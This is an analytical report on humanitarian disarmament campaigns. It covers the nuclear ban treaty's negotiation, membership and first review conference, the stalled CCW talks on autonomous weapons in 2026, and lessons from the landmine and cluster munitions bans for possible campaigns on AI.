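Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica chaired the negotiations and circulated a complete draft on 22 May 2017. The final treaty, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), forbids parties to develop, test, make, possess or transfer nuclear weapons "under any circumstances". It also forbids them to use the weapons, threaten to use them or host another country's.

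Article 1 also forbids parties to assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. The mine ban treaty has almost the same clause, and campaigners wanted it in the nuclear ban because it applies to allies of nuclear-armed states. A party with no warheads would still break the rule if it helped plan a nuclear strike.

Campaigners had most influence over help for victims and the clean-up of contaminated land. The International Committee of the Red Cross recounts on its law and policy blog that ICAN and others campaigned strongly for both, arguing that the new treaty should not fall behind the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. The May draft required help for victims only from states "in a position to do so", and on contaminated land it gave states only a right to ask for assistance. In *Victim Assistance in the Nuclear Weapon Ban Treaty* (2017), Harvard Law School's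 International Human Rights Clinic welcomed these first steps but asked for a more comprehensive and detailed approach. Article 36, a British organisation, also published a paper on strengthening the text, *Victim assistance and environmental remediation in the nuclear ban treaty*, before talks resumed in June.

In the final version, Article 6 requires each party to assist victims under its jurisdiction, without that qualification, and to take "necessary and appropriate measures" towards cleaning up contaminated areas. No earlier multilateral treaty on weapons of mass destruction included such duties, according to ICRC's *Victim assistance and environmental remediation obligations*. Another page on the Red Cross blog, *Bonnie Docherty*, credits Docherty, a Harvard lawyer who advised ICAN, with a key role in securing these provisions. Docherty concluded in a 2018 article that humanitarian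 disarmament had been the model for the negotiations and had shaped the treaty's provisions. She was describing her own side's work, but the changes between the May draft and the final text support her conclusion.

Survivors and their organisations influenced the preamble, which mentions the suffering of the *hibakusha*, the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the disproportionate effect of nuclear tests on indigenous peoples. It also recognises the work of non-governmental organisations. A preamble creates no duties, but lawyers can use it when an article's meaning is unclear.

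Campaigners did not get everything they wanted. They had asked for express bans on financing nuclear weapons, on letting them pass through a party's territory, and on planning for their use. The treaty mentions none of these, partly because some delegations thought the clause on assistance was enough. Supporters have since tried to recover the point on money by interpretation. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026) lists ownership in the nuclear arms industry among the forms of assistance that umbrella states give. (Umbrella states are countries without nuclear weapons that rely on an ally's.)

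Article 7 makes a party that has used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for helping the parties it harmed. No such state has joined, so this responsibility currently binds nobody, and the main duty falls on the countries where the explosions took place.

### Who has joined, and who has not

The treaty needed 50 ratifications and entered into force on 22 January 2021. Growth has slowed since then. In 2025, only Ghana ratified and only Kyrgyzstan signed. They brought the total to 99 states, a majority of the world's countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025). Tonga joined in 2026. The treaty now has 75 parties and a further 26 signatories.

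In this phase, ICAN mostly lobbies governments in their capitals. Its *TPNW progress* tracks how close each signatory is to ratifying and offers kits with the documents a ministry needs. It also shows how long ratification can take. Algeria, where France tested nuclear weapons, announced in October 2020 that it intended to ratify "in the very near future" but still has not done so. Brazil, a sponsor of the mandate and the first state to sign, has not ratified either.

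Support is strongest in the regions where ICAN and the lead states concentrated their efforts. Every African state is a party, a signatory or a regular supporter in UN votes, and about three-quarters of the states in the Americas are parties. In Oceania, 12 of 16 states are parties, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). But most of these countries had already renounced nuclear weapons through regional treaties that made Latin America, the South Pacific and Africa nuclear-weapon-free zones. Kyrgyzstan's foreign minister described signing the ban as a continuation of his country's choice to join a similar zone in Central Asia. Such governments had to give up little to join the ban, which helps to explain how a small campaign could recruit so many of them.

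Hardly any of the governments that would have to change their behaviour have joined the treaty. Micronesia opposes it, and the Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests, remains undecided. Both depend on the United States for their defence. Europe has 29 of the world's 33 umbrella states, and its only parties to the treaty are Austria, Ireland, Malta, San Marino and the Holy See. Sweden voted for the text in 2017, decided two years later not to sign, and joined NATO in 2024. Norway, which had paid for much of the campaign, has not signed.

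The number of states that ICAN can easily recruit is also limited. Norwegian People's Aid counts 41 states that vote for the treaty at the UN but have not signed it, and 44 that oppose it. Once ICAN has won over the first group, it will have to persuade governments that rely on nuclear weapons.

### The first review conference

The parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel. Forty-six other states came as observers, and nearly 150 countries took part in some form. The conference, whose president was the South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo, adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons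 ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

The main practical result was a UN-managed programme for people harmed by nuclear explosions, including more than 2,000 tests. It will match affected communities with governments, organisations and others that offer money or help. The parties put off creating an international trust fund but promised to work towards one. The absence of the states that carried out the tests matters most here, because they have both the responsibility and the money. Karina Lester, an Aboriginal Australian whose father was blinded by British tests in 1953, said on Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) that people still feel the effects 73 years later.

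In their declaration, the parties rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on all other states to join the treaty, as Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports. They also warned that AI in nuclear command and early warning systems could increase the danger, and asked nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. ICAN had held an event on this subject with Austria and Mexico the day before.

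### Has the ban changed anything?

Critics point out that the treaty has not removed a single warhead. The researcher Jenny Nielsen observed in 2019 that it had not yet changed the policies of nuclear-armed states, according to a summary in A Guide to Civil Resistance, and seven years later that is still true. Norwegian People's Aid, a member of ICAN's steering group, estimates that 9,745 warheads were available for military use in early 2026, up from 9,272 in 2017, when states adopted the ban. The estimate comes from its monitor, which is funded by Austria and uses data from the Federation of American Scientists. The total number of warheads fell slightly in 2025, but only because Russia and the United States dismantled some they had already retired. ICAN's *2025 Nuclear Weapons Spending Reaches $119 billion* puts spending by the nine nuclear-armed states in 2025 at $118.8 billion, 19 per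 cent more than the year before. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and in March France announced its first increase in warheads for decades.

None of this shows that the ban made matters worse. The United States had made plans before 2017 to modernise its arsenal, China was building up its own, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 frightened Europe. The totals would probably be much the same without the treaty.

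According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, some opponents go further and argue that the ban is divisive and could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty. There is little sign of this among the countries that joined. Talk of acquiring nuclear weapons grew in 2025 and early 2026 mainly in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, all of which rejected the ban.

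The treaty's supporters answer that it was meant to work through stigma, which takes time. Norwegian People's Aid notes that the ban has been gaining members at roughly the pace of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention in their early years. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the United States and the Soviet Union sponsored both of those treaties, while no nuclear-armed state has joined the ban. Membership growth also does not show whether the ban affects states that have not joined.

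If stigma were growing, it should appear first in democratic allies of the United States, where ICAN has partners and voters can put pressure on governments. There were early hints of it in 2022, when Germany, Norway, Belgium, the Netherlands and Australia sent observers to the first meeting of the treaty's parties. But Germany and Norway did not attend the third meeting in March 2025, and since the invasion of Ukraine many umbrella states have increased their role in nuclear strike exercises.

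Banks and pension funds offer somewhat better evidence. In January 2018 ABP, the large Dutch public employees' pension fund, announced that it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons, and referred to changing attitudes in society and internationally. The ban may well have contributed. But Norway's state pension fund had begun excluding such companies more than ten years earlier, so investors had other reasons too. The companies also sell to governments, which are spending more.

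At the review conference, ICAN's Melissa Parke claimed two new effects. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of veterans of its nuclear tests a week earlier, and France had just expanded its law on compensation for test victims. Parke said that both governments knew this was a key issue for the conference. Veterans and survivors had pressed for such measures for many years, so the timing alone is weak evidence for her claim. Still, a nuclear-armed state can help victims without giving up any weapons, so the ban's supporters have a better chance of influencing its treatment of victims than the size of its arsenal.

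## Why has Stop Killer Robots not yet obtained a treaty?

Supporters of the nuclear ban got their negotiations because 113 states in the UN General Assembly could outvote the nuclear powers. Even more states, 163, voted in October 2026 for negotiations on autonomous weapons. But supporters of a treaty on these weapons have pursued it mainly in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where one government can block a decision. On 21 November 2026, the CCW's parties agreed to keep drafting until 2028, without deciding whether the result will be legally binding.

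### A ban on weapons few people had seen

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, picks out and attacks targets without further human intervention. Simple ones, such as ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles, have existed for decades. In 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic warned in *Losing Humanity* that armies might soon let machines choose human targets. In April 2013, a coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Human Rights Watch coordinated it in the early years, and several organisers, including Jody Williams, had worked on the landmine ban. The coalition has since shortened its name to Stop Killer Robots and grown to about 270 organisations in some seventy countries.

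The campaign's first demand closely resembled the earlier bans. It wanted states to prohibit the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons" before anyone deployed them. Within seven months the CCW agreed to discuss the subject, which is very fast for a disarmament forum. The simplicity of the demand then became a handicap, because governments could truthfully say that they had no such weapons and planned none, and could ask whether a total ban would cover missile defences that hardly anyone wanted to abolish.

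Between 2019 and 2021 the campaign changed its demand. It now asks for a general duty to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. States would prohibit weapons that people cannot control in this sense and weapons that target people, and would regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended something similar in May 2021. A government could now keep its missile defences and still support the treaty. The new demand is less absolute, and Human Rights Watch credits the absolute ban on mines with stigmatising them, but the campaign probably could not have kept its old demand and attracted states with modern armed forces.

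### Majorities in New York, consensus in Geneva

The talks in Geneva stayed informal until December 2016, when a review conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts, as the CCW's *Final report* (2017) records. The group is open to all parties, and most speakers are diplomats. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that it negotiate a binding treaty. The group produced eleven non-binding principles instead, and the next review conference, in 2021, also ended without a negotiating mandate.

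Supporters then took the question to the General Assembly as well, where they could win votes. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on a resolution every year since 2023:

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
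| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the draft elements in the CCW |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on an instrument in the CCW |

The number of states supporting the UN General Assembly's resolutions has hardly changed, but each resolution has gone further than the one before. In 2025 the Assembly asked the experts to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations", a clause that Stop Killer Robots (2025) highlighted. A year later it called for negotiations. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the United States voted for the first resolution but joined Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel in voting against the last. Løvold openly favours a treaty in his newsletter on the laws of war, and he followed the Geneva talks more closely than most journalists did.

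Voting for these resolutions commits a government to little. An "instrument" can be a voluntary code, and a state that dislikes binding rules can vote for talks in the CCW knowing that another state will probably block them. The figure of 163 is therefore a poor estimate of how many states would sign a treaty.

In 2023 the experts in Geneva got a new mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025). Their Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, drafted these elements in a "rolling text", which he revised between sessions. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the text was good enough to start negotiations. Two months later, a working paper submitted to the CCW (2025) listed 44 states, including France, Germany and Pakistan. By September 2026 there were more than 70 (Automated Decision Research, 2026), of which 66 were parties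 to the CCW, just over half of its membership (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

The campaign keeps these counts for the same reason the landmine campaign kept its list. Getting states to endorse a particular text was also a better test of support than a General Assembly vote, because a government that signed it could no longer say the subject needed more study.

### What the experts agreed

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, the experts describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of a weapon and technological components that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. They exclude cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing.

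According to the elements, armed forces should use such weapons under responsible human command and control. They should set suitable limits on an operation's scale, duration, area and kinds of target, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too readily. The elements also rule out transferring responsibility for using a weapon to a machine.

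Much of this resembles what the Red Cross and the campaign had asked for since 2021, especially the limits on targets, time and place. Their influence on the wording is harder to trace than in the landmine talks, because diplomats rewrote the text many times and several governments made similar proposals. The text does not include the prohibitions they wanted. The Red Cross told the review conference that the experts had confirmed general principles of humanitarian law but had not agreed on what to ban or restrict. A ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had wide support but did not get into the final text.

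That is a common result of drafting by consensus, in which any delegation can ask for a deletion. Belgium had warned the group against a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will. One person familiar with the September session told the Washington Post that American and Russian delegates had weakened the text through "a thousand paper cuts". The states that accepted the text may not all have understood it the same way. Türkiye put its own understanding of the elements on record as a condition of joining, according to a United Nations transcript. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?".

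### The New York forum and the seven states

Nigeria hosted a forum in New York on 23 September, during the General Assembly's week of high-level meetings. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines co-sponsored it, along with the UN human rights office, the Red Cross, The Elders (a group of former leaders) and the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank that also campaigns on advanced AI.

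Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said there that the time for discussing whether to act was over. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, took more account of the doubters. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), he wanted rules that preserved human control and assured states that restraint would not harm their legitimate security interests. The institute's Anna Hehir said states had already agreed to a draft text by consensus. This overstates what happened in September, when the experts agreed on elements without deciding whether they belonged in a treaty.

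The institute is best known for open letters, but it also sponsored a meeting with six governments and, in October, published a poll in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty. Four of the six governments then joined Ireland, New Zealand and Panama in a formal proposal, described by Løvold (2026) in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. They wanted the CCW to hold 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and have a draft protocol by the end of that year. The meeting may have helped bring them together, but Austria, Brazil and Mexico had worked for a treaty for years without the institute's help.

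Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable on 23 October, with 15 days of talks a year and a draft protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots insisted on a one-year timetable. It said states should reject any mandate aimed at less than a protocol as "a meaningless waste of resources".

The United States answered with a working paper on 4 November. It argued that a non-binding document would be best because governments could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed a first version of the document by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031.

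### Five days and a night in Geneva

The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over when and how observers could speak. Russia had already stopped two smaller CCW meetings from adopting their agendas the week before. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold 2026) explains that Russia wanted to confine observers to one slot at the end of the day, and to let any party end that slot by complaining that a statement was political. Its main target was the European Union, which is only an observer and regularly used its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland, the United States and Britain objected, and Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say.

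The dispute had begun by November 2025, when Australia and 49 other states told the CCW (2025) of their deep concern about attempts to shut observers out. That year's annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, because the parties had agreed to skip the general debate. Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning of the review conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted the agenda, but they still discussed autonomous weapons.

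Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted supporters again in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The figure is probably about right, since the Swiss news service Swissinfo, quoted in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also wrote that nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating binding rules. If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they made up 77 per cent of its members, well over the two-thirds that could have decided the matter under the rules of the Oslo landmine conference.

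Instead, the majority spent the last two days making concessions. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the sequence:

- **Thursday evening.** Square brackets, which mark wording that states have not accepted, surrounded all the main parts of Schialer's proposal. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
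- **Friday afternoon.** A new draft proposed to negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- **Friday night.** This became a plain "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
- **About 2:00 on Saturday.** The text said "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer settled whether the instrument would be binding.
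- **By 3:30.** "Elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold reports that Russia objected to the word "negotiate" at the end of the talks, and that its head of delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP story in The New Indian Express, reports that the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, afterwards confirmed only that "some countries" had rejected the word. The talks ended shortly before five in the morning.

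Observers disagree about how much the United States was to blame. Løvold's headline blames Russia and the United States equally. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises a Guardian report in which diplomats said that Russia was deliberately filibustering while the American delegates looked for wording everyone could accept. Both accounts could be true, since the United States opposed a binding mandate before the conference but did not need to obstruct one that Russia was already blocking.

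### What the parties adopted

The official final document corrects the press coverage in places and shows that the talks did not simply "collapse". 日本時事新聞 reports from the adopted version that the parties instructed the expert group to draw up an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to set out how humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should put that law into practice, so Løvold's complaint that it has "no clear content" is somewhat overstated. The group must also consider whether the law needs codifying and developing. Its report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

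The result falls between the proposals, though nearer to the American one in what it demands:

| Text | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument, legal form undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

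This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which called only for elements. The Swiss foreign ministry called it significant progress, while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". The campaign has the better case on the main point, because the mandate lets drafting continue without committing anyone to a treaty. Thöni told AFP that the work should establish which weapons the law forbids and which it merely regulates. That is close to what the campaign wants, but the phrase that would have required it was removed at about three in the morning.

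The expert group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and again for ten days in 2028. The CCW's parties could then adopt a binding protocol if they all agree. They could also issue a non-binding text, extend the work or receive a report in which the experts agree on nothing new. Either Russia or the United States can block a protocol by withholding consent, in the expert group or later at the parties' meeting.

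### A treaty outside the CCW?

Campaigners have talked for years about leaving. According to Løvold, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, told a radio interviewer just before the conference that she did not expect Russia and the United States to accept legal limits there. She urged Norway and other governments to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. After the conference, Løvold wrote that states serious about the problem would have to go elsewhere. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the Guardian that states could negotiate such a treaty in 15 months.

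Supporters could start treaty negotiations outside the CCW in two ways. One or more governments could invite willing states to a conference, as Canada did for landmines, or the General Assembly could vote for negotiations, as it did on nuclear weapons. Meetings outside the CCW have laid some groundwork. Costa Rica hosted a regional conference on autonomous weapons in 2023, Austria hosted one for 144 states in Vienna in 2024, and the Assembly held consultations in New York in 2025. In October 2026, Belgium warned that failure to adopt a mandate to negotiate a treaty would weaken confidence in the CCW, and supporters could use that warning to argue for negotiating elsewhere.

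The campaign seems to lack a government that will name a date and a place for negotiations. Austria said in September that it was ready to work with all states willing to negotiate, but it formally proposed a protocol inside the CCW. Norway also asked for a strong mandate there. The new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028, which may be its most important effect.

Some states also have a serious objection to a treaty that the main military powers don't join. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules, not necessarily legally binding, agreed by all relevant states, including those with advanced technology. China abstained in the October vote, and Russia, North Korea and the United States voted no. If Japan joined a treaty that none of these four accepted, it would limit its own forces but not its neighbours' weapons. Supporters can reply that stigma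 might restrain the powers that stay out, but countries that feel threatened find this harder to believe since the withdrawals from the mine treaty.

### Why a majority has not been enough

The consensus rule explains how the talks failed in November, but not why supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have stayed in them. Landmine campaigners also lost under this rule, at the 1995–96 review, and Canada started a separate process within months. The supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty have had the same option since at least 2021.

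The most likely reason is that these weapons are worth more to armies than mines were. A drone that can finish an attack by itself keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, and jamming is routine in Ukraine. According to the Guardian, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye were among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. France and Germany had signed the 2025 paper that called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating an "instrument", so supporting talks did not mean supporting a treaty. A process without such countries would start with a weaker coalition than the landmine process, since Britain and France both came to Ottawa.

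The German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer predicted much of this difficulty in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021). They compared the campaign with the efforts to ban blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, looking at how campaigners presented the issue, whom they worked with and which institution they chose. They concluded that the campaign was unlikely to get a binding treaty because it had modelled its strategy on earlier successes without adapting it to autonomous weapons.

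Autonomous weapons differ considerably from landmines and cluster munitions. A campaigner can hold up a landmine at a press conference, but autonomy is a function that many weapons can have, and a software update can add it to a drone that a soldier previously had to steer. Mines and cluster munitions had thousands of known victims, while autonomous weapons had hardly any in 2021. A UN panel reported that year that such weapons might have pursued retreating fighters in Libya, but it did not say whether they had killed anyone. Blinding lasers also had hardly any victims, and states banned them in 1995, before armies used them. But armies did not value those lasers highly, so this success offers campaigners limited encouragement.

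Rosert and Sauer also thought the campaign relied on the wrong argument. It often said that machines could not tell civilians from soldiers. In an earlier article, *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* (2019), they pointed out that this objection weakens as the technology improves. They preferred to argue that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity however accurate the machine is. The American paper of November 2026 claims that autonomy can make attacks safer for civilians. To rebut this, a campaign that objects only to inaccurate machines would need data that armies control.

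Autonomous weapons now have reported victims. Løvold notes press reports from August 2026 linking their use in Ukraine to civilian deaths, and Brazil told the conference that these were no longer weapons of the future. Evidence is still harder to collect than it was for mines, because a drone's wreckage seldom shows whether a person chose the target. Some campaign material also cites Israeli and American strikes in Gaza and Iran in which AI systems helped find targets. Those systems raise serious questions about human judgement, but they do not fit the definition the experts adopted in September if an officer approves each strike.

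That definition partly addresses the second difficulty, at least until states dispute what it means. The campaign has also moved closer to the authors' advice by asking for human control instead of a ban on one class of weapon, but it has still not obtained a negotiating mandate. This suggests that better arguments would have helped only a little. Meanwhile, the fighting in Ukraine has strengthened the military case for autonomy among the armed forces watching it most closely.

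Ukraine is a more hopeful example for the campaign. Although it is at war and depends heavily on drones, the Guardian listed it among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. The complete ban that campaigners asked for in 2013 would be much harder for it to accept.

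## Why did the three campaigns get different results, and would their method work for AI?

Fourteen months after Canada invited governments to ban landmines, more than 120 of them signed the treaty. States adopted the nuclear ban less than seven months after the mandate to negotiate it. Stop Killer Robots is in its fourteenth year, and states have still not agreed to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. These differences are useful for thinking about AI only if the campaigns helped cause them, and scholars disagree about how much they did.

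### Did campaigners cause the treaties?

Rutherford gives campaigners most of the credit, arguing that they put mines on the international agenda and then got states to act. The timing supports him, since the campaign began well before Canada took the lead. But the timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused what followed, and the campaign also benefited from having little else on the arms control agenda.

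*Humanitarian Arms Control, Symbiotic Functionalism and the Concept of Middlepowerhood* argues that the landmine campaign gained momentum because a few governments, above all Canada's, had changed how they thought about governing. They had once kept foreign policy to themselves but now shared the work with outside organisations. On this view, campaigners and officials were not competing for power, because each could do things the other could not.

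The two accounts mostly explain different steps. Campaigners had spent four years making mines a public problem, which helps explain why Canada chose mines rather than another weapon. Without Canada, though, the campaigners would have been left with the weak protocol of May 1996.

The end of the Cold War also made a difference. In the 1970s some people already recognised the human cost of landmines, cluster munitions and the arms trade, but they could not overcome opposition within and between states. *Changing History? Innovation and Continuity in Contemporary Arms Control* points out that humanitarian treaties succeeded only after the superpower rivalry ended, but rejects this as a full explanation. The landmine case supports that judgement. The review that left mines legal took place several years after the Cold War, and the ban was adopted at Oslo only sixteen months later. World politics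 had barely changed in between, but Canada had offered a different forum and a deadline.

Finally, armies could do without mines. This explains a good deal about which states joined the treaty, but low military value seems to matter less to whether a treaty is adopted. States also adopted a ban on nuclear weapons, which their owners value more than any other weapons.

Military value is also partly a matter of opinion. In the 1990s, campaigners lowered the perceived value of mines with studies that found they had little effect on the outcome of wars, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised it again. Stohl, in *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention*, thought withdrawal was very unlikely to give the four countries then planning it a significant military advantage. Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) criticizes how little public discussion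 there was of where and how their forces would use mines. The four countries left anyway, as did Finland. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes this as the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

### The cluster munitions test

Several NATO armies held large stocks of cluster munitions and considered them useful against troops and vehicles spread over a wide area. The Cluster Munition Coalition, a group of organisations that Human Rights Watch helped to found in 2003, wanted a ban anyway. If campaigners had won the mine ban only because armies hardly needed mines, they should have failed with cluster munitions.

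In 2006 the CCW's review conference failed to agree on negotiating a treaty on cluster munitions. Sweden presented a declaration there in favour of a new treaty, but only 25 states supported it. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo, although some people feared that too few would come. In May 2008, more than 110 states agreed on a ban in Dublin. A lead state therefore doesn't need a large majority before it acts, since Norway started with fewer declared supporters than the proposed autonomous weapons treaty has now.

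Human Rights Watch's *111 Nations Agree Landmark Ban Cluster Bombs* (2008) credits the organisation with coordinating work on the negotiations, defeating attempts to weaken the text and countering American pressure on allies. This is a campaigner's account of its own victory. Britain and other NATO members did accept the ban against American wishes, which supports part of the claim. But the campaign overcame military objections partly because negotiators gave these countries concessions. The convention lets its parties take part in military operations with states that still use cluster munitions, and its definition excludes some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions.

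The convention has held up well among its members. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports 112 parties and 12 signatories, and no confirmed use by any party since 2008. The lack of use is impressive, although governments that expected to use the weapon were less likely to join. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first party to leave. New states are also joining more slowly, according to a July 2026 paper for the convention's review conference (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026).

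Cluster munitions seem to carry less stigma than mines among countries outside the treaty. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Eighteen non-members produce them, could produce them or have not ruled out doing so. The weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, one of the highest annual totals the coalition has recorded. In 2026 the United States and Türkiye disclosed plans to send more of them to Ukraine. A campaign can therefore get a treaty on a weapon that armies value, but the countries whose armies value it most will probably stay out and keep using it.

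### Who elected the campaigners?

Many lawyers, diplomats and activists welcomed the mine ban as a step towards democracy in international law, because it seemed to have come from below. The American law professor Kenneth Anderson (2000) disagreed in *The Ottawa Convention Banning Landmines*. He doubted that an "international civil society" existed in any democratic sense, or that any global process could be democratic. He thought the partnership between governments and campaigners had strengthened an international elite at the expense of democratic politics, which he believed had to be local.

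*Conceptual confusions in debating the role of NGOs for the democratic legitimacy* (Beijerman, 2018) sets out both sides of the debate over non-governmental organisations and democratic legitimacy. Defenders say that these organisations speak for people whom states ignore, bring knowledge to negotiations and keep a check on officials. Critics reply that many of them have few members to answer to, depend on donors and favour the priorities of rich countries. Some add that citizens of democracies already have a say through their own governments, so an organisation gives them "a second bite of the apple". Beijerman concludes that the two sides often mean different things by democratic legitimacy, which makes it hard for either to persuade the other.

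Two replies address Anderson's criticism more directly. *NGO Accountability Concerns* (2005) accepts "Who elected the NGOs?" as a fair question but objects that elections are only one way to hold an organisation to account. Schmitz, in *International NGOs*, argues that an organisation's legitimacy depends only partly on claims to represent people, and that what matters is how it speaks for them. Such answers did not satisfy Anderson, who argues in *What NGO Accountability Means* that sound internal management does not justify a role in global government that campaigners seek by claiming to represent the world's peoples.

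Anderson is right about some of the rhetoric. Beier, who is more sympathetic to the cause, also doubts that the landmine campaign was an expression of global civil society, and worries that voices from the most heavily mined regions were missing. But the criticism is weaker against the treaty itself, because campaigners had no vote at Oslo and each government decided for itself whether to be bound. The partnership between governments and campaigners is more questionable when a government funds a campaign and then cites its demands as evidence of public support. This was a real risk when Norway funded work against nuclear weapons.

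The same question would be harder for an AI campaign to answer. Landmine survivors could speak about mines from experience, but most of the best-known people who warn about uncontrollable AI are specialists, and some have worked for AI companies.

### How a problem becomes a campaign

Governments usually hear only about dangers that some organisation has chosen to work on. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Carpenter used surveys, focus groups and studies of activist networks' websites to find out how organisations choose. Carpenter found that the best-connected organisations have the most influence over which problems the whole network takes seriously. They consider an issue's merits, but also how it fits into their network of colleagues, partner organisations and existing causes.

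Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, asked practitioners in focus groups what makes an issue attractive. Participants mentioned the people promoting it, the organisation that might adopt it, the political context, the nature of the issue and relations within the network. When they judged particular issues, they cited the last two most consistently.

Autonomous weapons are Carpenter's best-known example. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter asks why Human Rights Watch and similar organisations paid so little attention to these weapons between 2004 and 2012, although specialists were lobbying them to act. Once Human Rights Watch took the lead, others joined readily. Campaigners passed over depleted uranium ammunition, which people already blamed for thousands of illnesses, and remotely piloted drones, which the public cared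 about more than autonomous weapons. Visible harm and public concern were therefore not enough to produce a campaign. Individual careers may also have mattered, since staff who had worked on earlier bans brought their skills and contacts to the new campaign.

This suggests that the support of one central humanitarian organisation could help people who want limits on frontier AI more than many extra signatures on a letter. It would bring experienced lobbyists and partners who already know the diplomats. But such organisations also consider the nature of the issue, and it is hard to persuade them to take up a danger that is mostly in the future and has no agreed remedy.

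### What a campaign needs

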